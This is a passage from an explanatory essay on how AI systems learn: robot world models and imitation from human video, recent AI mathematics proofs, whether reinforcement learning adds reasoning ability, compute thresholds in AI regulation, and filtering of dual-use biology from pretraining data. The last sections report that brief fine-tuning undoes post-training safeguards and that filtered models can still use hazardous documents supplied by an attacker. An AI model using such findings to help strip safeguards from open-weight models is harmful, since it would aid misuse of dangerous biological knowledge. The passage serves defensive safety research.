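A video generator can in principle do the same job by producing a short clip of each movement's result. Assran and colleagues tried this with an early version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which had trained on 20 million hours of video. They fine-tuned it on robot recordings so that its video would respond to the arm's movements. Using Cosmos, the robot reached target positions in 80% of trials and grasped a box in 20%, but it never grasped a cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Using the V-JEPA 2 planner in the same laboratory, it placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

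Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even though it compared only 80 candidates at a time instead of 800. At that speed, a single pick-and-place trial takes over an hour. Cosmos is slow because a generator has to work out the whole picture instead of a summary. The small number of candidates may have caused some of the failures, so the result doesn't show that video generators are unsuitable for robots. But a planner acts on the generator's mistakes about physics, so those mistakes matter more than they would in a film clip.

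### More robot data and a single goal picture

Meta's next system no longer needed the intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, over 240 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had used. The largest predictor was given one picture of the finished task and had to grasp, lift or move an object. The researchers compared it with two models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5, which receive a written instruction instead of a goal picture.

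| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the models received their goals in different forms and the π models had been fine-tuned on recordings from the same type of robot. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those recordings, which mostly show objects being moved from place to place. If so, the arm may have been capable of lifting, but the model had too few examples to connect the movement with the word, much as missing captions seem to limit counting in image models.

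Smaller versions of RoboJEPA often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion weights kept it closed. In a simulated object-pushing task, no version succeeded until its training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. A safety test on a small model could therefore miss an ability that a larger one trained on the same data would have.

With so much robot data, it is harder to credit the results to web video, but the video encoder still mattered. RoboJEPA uses the encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to summarize each part of a scene in more detail. With the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, making the predictor larger did not reliably improve results.

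### Adding human video to robot training

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a vision-language model and also learn to output movements. They learn the movements mostly from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Patel in 2025 that its robots could fold laundry and attempt to clean the kitchen in a home that was new to them. These robots got general knowledge from the web through the vision-language model, but learned their movements from teleoperation. The company later also trained its π0.5 model by giving it spoken instructions, such as to put a cup in the sink. Levine said that learning from watching people would come eventually.

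Features learned from web video can reduce the number of robot recordings such a policy needs. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's features to a vision-language-action model and raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. On a real robot putting a yellow bowl on a plate, the new version did better than the original even when trained on a fifth as many recordings. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that ordinary video can replace much of the robot data when a model learns to predict a robot's view.

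Human video can also contain behaviour that robot recordings lack. *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a separate system despite its name, trained on videos of people before it learned from a robot. When it missed an object, it opened the gripper and tried again. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 did not retry, because their robot training data contained no second attempts. The researchers think the human videos taught the model when to retry but did not teach it new physical skills. This seems right, because it succeeded about half the time on a banana-picking task, the same as π0.5.

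The hardest test is to show a robot a video of a task it has never practised. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, filmed people doing more than 50 tasks and recorded robots doing the same ones, which gave them 11,700 matched pairs of real recordings and another 10,000 in simulation. They trained nine existing models on these pairs and tested them on five new tasks. In simulation, the best model succeeded in only 13% of trials. On real robots, where human judges decided what counted as success, the best was XSkill, a model designed to find skills that people and robots have in common:

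| XSkill on real robots | Success |
|---|---|
| Tasks included in training | 63% |
| New tasks, from a human video alone | 29% |
| New tasks, after ten robot demonstrations of each as well | 49% |
| New tasks, with only the ten demonstrations and no earlier training | 28% |

Watching a person helped a robot with the earlier training about as much as ten robot demonstrations helped an untrained one. That would usefully reduce the need for robot demonstrations. But the new tasks were simpler than the training tasks, so the drop from 63% to 29% understates how much the robot depended on practice.

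Zhou and colleagues also varied how closely the robot's surroundings matched the video. If the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag, the robot might have the same tea bag, the tea bag in another place, loose leaves, or only matcha powder, which has to be stirred in. After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task, four models succeeded on average in 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% of trials at these four levels. A new layout or a similar object made little difference, but the models failed more often when the same purpose required a different action.

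All this footage was filmed for training, with objects that matched the robot's. In casual video, the camera moves, hands block the view and people leave out steps, so direct imitation would probably work less well. So far, casual video has helped robots mainly by training encoders such as V-JEPA 2's.

### Whether a robot can outdo its demonstrator

A robot that copies people could outperform them by leaving out their mistakes, as the chess models did. But copying more exactly doesn't always help much. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on demonstrations in a simulated kitchen. With 2,900 demonstrations per task, a model with 649 million weights deviated 23% less from the demonstrated actions than one with 44 million, but it completed only 58% of tasks, compared with the smaller model's 55%. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations were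 too similar, because software had generated them from a small set of human originals. The larger model may have just become better at reproducing the same few ways of doing a task.

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) studied tasks at which the human demonstrators nearly always failed. Operators used virtual-reality equipment to steer a two-armed robot as it carried a plate of eight loose tomatoes, passed a marker between its grippers and stood it upright, or poured wine. An AI coding agent then wrote guardrails, which are short programs that correct the operator's commands. For the tomatoes, one guardrail kept the two grippers at the same height so that the plate stayed level. After each round of ten attempts, the agent used the recordings to find out what had gone wrong and revised its programs.

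| | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with guardrails | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained robot with guardrails | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained robot without guardrails | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The trained robot did far better than an unaided operator, and on two tasks it did so even without guardrails. But it had learned from attempts corrected by the guardrails, and it never did better than an operator who had the same help. A robot that learned from the operators' unaided attempts failed every time without guardrails and succeeded at most 20% of the time with them. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little, but the guardrails clearly helped.

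The operators' failures also reflect the difficulty of remote control more than a lack of human skill. They had to judge distances through a headset and couldn't feel the plate or the bottle, while most people can carry a plate of tomatoes across a room with their own hands. The Minecraft model is the better example of a learner that overtook people using the same controls, and it needed 25 years of scored practice.

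## Reasoning ability: what comes from web text and what from later training

Scored practice took the Minecraft model past its human comparison group, and similar practice may lie behind the most impressive results in AI so far, which are in mathematics. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that ε must shrink like this in every arrangement. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, in which ε never falls below a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026). Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown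 that this number can be 0.014.

Specialists had failed to settle the question for nearly 80 years, but Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, points out that most of them had been trying to prove the conjecture. In his commentary, which Marcus excerpts in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Pretraining easily explains the familiarity, since experts in algebraic number theory already knew the tools that the proof applies to geometry. The source of the patience is less obvious, because people rarely publish approaches that led nowhere.

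Larger results followed within months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by the count in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it is valid.

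Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so it shows what a specialist and a model can do together. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

Some successes involved no new reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that OpenAI's models first found answers to ten supposedly open Erdős problems mostly by searching the literature, and later produced more than ten new solutions. Other proofs combine known ideas in a new way. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis, uses many things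 that people had toyed with but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis seemed quite different to him on a first look.

### What developers disclose about the training

OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also says the model was trained for general reasoning. General training can still include a lot of mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that AI companies trained their models on mathematics, which is well suited to training because answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes.

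The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists public web pages, licensed data, user data and material from human trainers as training data for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to reward written reasoning that led to successful output. It has not disclosed the model's size or the details of its data and methods.

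Other remarks suggest that later training matters a great deal. A model that OpenAI was still training initially solved two problems from First Proof, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI researchers estimated that it solved at least three more as training continued. Members of the company's mathematics olympiad team told Scientific American that they had achieved surprising gains by combining reinforcement learning with much longer thinking times, up to hours per problem.

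Contamination is a concern even for unsolved problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge for almost a year and entered all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI told Buckmaster its model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions.

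We have to rely on smaller, open models to find out what each stage of training contributes, because we have so little information about the leading ones.

### How web text can teach reasoning

A model that has to predict "408" after "17 × 24 =" must do the whole multiplication at once. If a textbook shows the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each result is easy to predict from what comes before it. A model can lower its loss on thousands of such passages by learning the procedure, which then works for numbers it has never seen together. School materials, forum answers and computer code contain an enormous number of worked examples.

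In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents from which models learn to reason. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they estimated how strongly each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data had influenced each answer. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematical tasks, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, often because they demonstrated the method with a formula or in code. The tasks were elementary and the influence scores are estimates, but this is fairly direct evidence that models learn methods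 as well as facts from web text.

Later work found signs of self-correction in pretraining too. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave models reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes and checked whether the models still reached the right answer. The ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily.

However, base models seldom use it without prompting. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, with a version they had trained further by reinforcement learning. On competition problems, the base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per response and the trained one about 5.7 times. The base model's low rate fits the scarcity of false starts in web text. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviour they already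 have.

### Whether later training only brings out existing ability

A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it extend its reasoning. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, so it must already have learned most of what it needed. But the Qwen model had already been through post-training. The example reasoning also came from a stronger Google model, so some of the gain may reflect the Google model's way of approaching problems.

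Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them.

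After reinforcement learning, a model can be much better on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of nine problems in 10% of its attempts and never solves the tenth. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of six problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
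|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 54% |
| 10 | 59% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |

The curves cross at 11 attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a quick answer, but it can no longer solve three problems that the base model sometimes could.

Reinforcement learning can cause such losses because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. Training on easier problems also changes which answers the model tends to give, and may make the rare solution rarer. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a mathematical test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more problems than the version trained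 with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could account for some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. On a test of school mathematics, the model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had answered correctly. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible.

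A more recent experiment found the same thing for easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning but answered correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

These results suggest that the ability comes from pretraining, but not necessarily from web text. Most of the experiments used Qwen models, whose developers added machine-written mathematics to the pretraining data. A Qwen base model may therefore have learned some of its reasoning from solutions that another model wrote.

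### A few decisions that redirect an answer

Zhang and colleagues measured more precisely what reinforcement learning had changed. On 120 AIME problems, training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

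Some of this gain came from a single word. The trained model always opened with "Alright", whereas the base model often started calculating at once. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. The rest of the gain depended on choices later in the answer. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce it, and neither did a method that makes the base model favour its own most probable answers.

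The experiment partly supports both sides. The base model could evidently carry out nearly all the steps of a correct solution. But knowing which step to take next is a large part of being good at mathematics, even if it affects only one token in 25. Each borrowed token changes everything that follows, and answers written this way were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed is at least partly avoidable.

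### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability

A model can gain what is in practice a new ability just by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a base model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the chance to 99.99% per step, the model will succeed about nine times in ten. The base model could technically already write the proof, but it would have only about a 4% chance of doing so even in a thousand attempts. The argument that reinforcement learning merely sharpens existing ability is therefore least informative about long tasks, such as those behind the recent results in mathematics.

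Longer training has also given different results from the short runs. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It did better than the starting model at many values of k, even on some tasks that the starting model failed in every attempt. The starting model had learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much a pure base model could improve.

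In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a base model with a trillion weights and used no reasoning written by people. In the first phase of training, the model became able to solve a wider range of problems. In a second, much longer phase, the range stayed about the same, but the model solved those problems more reliably. Tang and colleagues think each side of the dispute is right about a different phase. However, they describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", so even that expansion may have drawn on pretraining.

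Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without using the outputs of other companies' models, and it scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. This makes it less likely that strong results depend on copying another company's model. The company reports that performance improved log-linearly over a long run of reinforcement learning, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of training by a similar factor. It is unclear how many of the AIME problems the base model could have solved if given many attempts.

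The evidence is weaker for models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on questions that required looking up two things and comparing them. After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve five questions that the base version could not, but could no longer solve one that the base version could. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics, which the training had left out, the agent gained three problems and lost three.

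The most useful studies control both pretraining and later training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial problems built from basic operations, so they knew what each stage had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. It could extend a skill to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that setting.

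The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the current consensus is similar. Reinforcement learning makes a base model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. Beyond that limit, the model needs help to produce any successes it can learn from. Developers can start with easier problems and move to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) credits this approach with taking models beyond the abilities of their base versions. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way outperformed its base version at every k they tested.

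The mathematical results probably also depended on both web text and later training. A model trained on no number theory could not have reached the unit distance proof through practice in a reasonable time. Later training was almost certainly needed too, because a base model would have lost track of the argument long before the end, even if it had been trained on all of number theory.

### Why developers look beyond scraped text

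Developers have a practical reason to rely more on later training because the supply of text is limited. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) cites an estimate that the world's total stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, at a time when leading models used around 15 trillion. If each new generation used three times as much text as the last, the third new generation would need more than the whole stock. Caputo also points to reports that large pretraining runs had disappointed several leading companies well before the stock ran out, though he notes that others disagreed.

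Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A bigger crawl helps least with coverage. The web has plenty of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but few step-by-step records of how someone built one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations.

Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), shows that a model can generate additional pretraining data for itself from a fixed amount of human text, without help from a stronger model.

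Checkable tasks show a model whether its attempt worked, which is new information that rewritten text doesn't provide. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and had its AlphaProof model practise proving them, with the computer checking each proof. For hard problems, AlphaProof made up millions of similar ones and learned from them. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 contestants had solved. A separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

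Forethought asks whether data shortages would prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. So far, most improvements in data quality have come from collecting or imitating the work of skilled people. No such work exists above what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", so models have to produce better examples than any in their training data. Today's models can also use current AI methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A new method would come with no such material, so a model might be worse at using its own invention than at using the methods it replaced.

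Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time such an explosion takes. The argument is strongest for tasks that are easier to check than to do, such as proofs and programs, and weaker for judging which research question is worth pursuing, which may take months to find out. Forethought accepts that the benefits of reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent, and that missing data could considerably delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

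### Why pretraining size is a weak warning sign

Several of the abilities that matter most for safety produce results that a program can check, as it can check a proof. It can determine whether an input crashes software or gives access to a protected file, so reinforcement learning can train a model to find security flaws. Long programming jobs can be checked with tests that pass or fail, and the web contains few complete records of people doing hours of work. Finding flaws and working alone for long periods therefore probably depend heavily on later training, though the companies publish too little for outsiders to measure how heavily.

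In a passage quoted by Zvi, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. According to Understanding AI, it is equally possible that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even in that case, it would extend to computer security. The Decoder reports that Sebastian Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the company's training methods are general and should lead to progress in other sciences.

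Laws have mostly relied on an earlier measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, had a threshold of 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Fine-tuning it on a thousand examples, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with theirs, would barely change the total. Reinforcement learning that added a fifth to the computation would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Having the model think longer when it answers questions would add nothing, because that isn't training.

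Caputo, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that such laws assume new abilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. While that was true, regulators could watch a few companies with enormous computing resources and roughly predict what their next models could do. If progress comes from reasoning methods, more companies may reach the frontier by more varied routes, and the thresholds may miss them. The AI Act does refer to the cumulative computation used for training, but Caputo thinks this wording would have to be read very broadly to cover the source of reasoning models' abilities. He seems too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, which is plainly a form of training, but right about thinking time. He recommends more transparency and closer attention to data, new algorithms and the computing power that models use when they answer.

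The case for keeping the thresholds is still good. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely. Computation is measurable, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training, when no one can yet test the model's abilities. They agree that it is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine safety requirements by itself. The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate models on other grounds.

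Recent results strengthen this case in one respect, by showing that large-scale pretraining still makes reinforcement learning more effective. Tang and colleagues' trillion-weight model learned from fewer attempts than a 104-billion-weight version and reached a higher level of performance. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability will therefore probably exceed any reasonable threshold. Later developers may not, because a small model can learn from a strong model's written solutions at a fraction of the cost.

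Regulators also can't use a threshold to decide when to test a model. The First Proof model solved more problems from one day to the next after its pretraining had ended. A safety test of the base model, or of an early version, would have missed whatever the model learned afterwards, so developers need to repeat the tests during later training.

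## Experiments that change the web data to reduce risk

Tests of a finished model can reveal a dangerous ability or a worrying habit, but they can't show which part of the training data produced it. Suppose a developer finds that a model knows a lot about dangerous viruses. It may have learned this from a few thousand specialist papers or pieced it together from ordinary biology textbooks. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model again without the papers, in a paired comparison like the one Wang and colleagues made with web pictures.

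*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of web text about AI, reports that a single training run takes about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or more than two years on one chip. Researchers have therefore used models much smaller than commercial ones. Two kinds of web text clearly matter for safety. Technical writing on dangerous biology may affect what a model can do, and writing about AI may affect how it tends to behave.

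### Removing text on dangerous biology

Developers usually deal with hazardous knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain questions or by suppressing what it has learned. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check what goes in and what comes out. These checks disappear with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a series of earlier studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid the existing safeguards. (In each step, training adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

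Researchers tested whether a language model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that is useful for both medicine and weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialized material. They trained one model on all the data and removed documents about dual-use biology before training the others.

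Their filter works in two stages. The first uses key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searches every training document for these terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous material. Because the classifier processes so few documents, it needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the language model itself.

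The second stage, the classifier, matters because a leaflet on food hygiene may also mention pathogens several times. In the final 50 billion tokens, the term list flagged 9.36% of the documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them, so 4.96% were removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a strict filter that discarded everything the list flagged. For another model, they also used the classifier, but only on the final 50 billion tokens.

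The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need for a biological weapon. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering kept this knowledge low about as effectively as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. However, 50% is a modest score, so there was less knowledge for filtering to prevent than there would be in a leading model.

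The filtered models had the clearest advantage when the researchers acted as attackers and trained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with other safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal numbers whenever it processes harmful text. The knowledge may still be in the weights, so a little more training can restore access to it. A model trained on filtered data never learned the subject, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

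A model can still learn it from scratch. The attack in the experiment failed, but it used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A well-funded group with good data might still succeed.

### Hiding single words instead of whole documents

Removing a whole document because of one hazardous sentence also removes everything harmless in it. But keeping the document leaves that sentence in, and models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, a language model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French because a few of those pages quoted French sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer filter that removed single tokens.

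The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, which is closely related and therefore easy to damage by accident.

Take a travel article of 1,000 tokens, 30 of which explain how to treat altitude sickness. A document filter has to throw away 970 harmless tokens or keep the medical advice. A token filter keeps the article and leaves only those 30 tokens out of the training loss:

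L = −Σ mᵢ log q(tokenᵢ)

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the real token, as in ordinary next-token prediction, and mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Medical tokens therefore add nothing to the loss, so training does not improve the model's predictions of them.

Rathi and Radford tried two versions of this. In one, the model still receives the medical words as context for later words. The text stays coherent, but the model may learn something about the medical words because they help it predict what follows. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical word, which hides the words completely but makes the text choppier.

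The researchers compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million weights and varying how strict the filters were, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters reduced the models' medical knowledge by the same amount, the token filter reduced their knowledge of biology less.

### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To measure the effect of filtering, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach a filtered model's loss on medical papers. For the largest model, hiding medical tokens completely had the same effect as cutting computation more than 7,000-fold, while document filtering was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold.

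In these runs the amount of text grew with the number of weights, so computation grew with about the square of the number of weights. A 7,000-fold cut in computation therefore corresponds to about 84 times fewer weights (the square root of 7,000). By this rough calculation, the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one with 21 million. That is smaller than any model in the experiment, so the exact 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line. A 30-fold cut corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, well within the range tested.

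Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as C^−a for unfiltered models and as C^−b for filtered ones, where C is the amount of computation and b is smaller than a. If we count C in multiples of the amount at which the two curves meet, an unfiltered model needs only C^(b/a) to match a filtered one, and the slowdown is

C / C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a)

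If b were half of a, a hundredfold increase in computation would multiply the slowdown by ten. But the filtered models also improve as they grow, though more slowly, so a very large filtered model could contain more medical knowledge than a small unfiltered one. This matters because the danger depends on the knowledge a model contains, not on how far it lags behind another model.

The loss measures only how well a model predicts medical text, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models with questions. After token filtering, the models did no better than chance on questions from two medical exams, but they did not get noticeably worse in other subjects. Another language model rated their written answers to common health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, and about a quarter as coherent and relevant. Document filtering had a milder effect. The token-filtered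 models were also ten times more resistant to further training on medical text than a model treated with a leading method meant to erase the knowledge after it was learned.

Every filter misses some material, and a model may learn a lot from a few missed examples. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer lowers the threshold for removing tokens. A lower threshold also removes more harmless text, so the developer needs more pretraining to make up for the loss.

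### Removing knowledge and removing an ability

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Filtering left the models unable to recall this information, but they had still learned from the rest of their training data how to read a technical text and answer questions about it.

This weakens the filter's protection most against people who already have the relevant papers and mainly want help understanding them, and less against those who don't know what to look for. A chatbot with web access can also look up some of what the filter removed, although the company that runs it can block or monitor such searches. Someone who has downloaded a model can connect it to any collection of documents.

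Circuit breaking complements filtering here because it acts on how a model processes harmful text, including text from the user. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied the harmful text.

Filtering also works only if there is hazardous data to remove. The models that work out where people's photos were taken learned to do so from harmless holiday pictures, and developers couldn't remove all of those without ruining the models' general knowledge of places. An ability that depends mainly on reinforcement learning, as finding software flaws probably does, may also survive the removal of hazardous text.

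The harm that filtering does to legitimate science is harder to measure than the test results suggest. The same facts about how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, so a filter that hinders weapon designers also hinders vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher needs the related ones. They deliberately chose to remove too much, and nearly half the documents their strict filter discarded from the final stage were ones the classifier would have kept. The harm is easy to see in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where the model answered ordinary health questions too badly to be a good general assistant.

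A possible compromise is to keep the knowledge but control access to it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) studies how to confine dual-use knowledge to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. The developer could then switch them on for a hospital or vaccine laboratory whose identity it has checked. With an open-weight model, the developer would have to leave the modules out of the download, because users could otherwise switch them on themselves.

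### What developers say they filter

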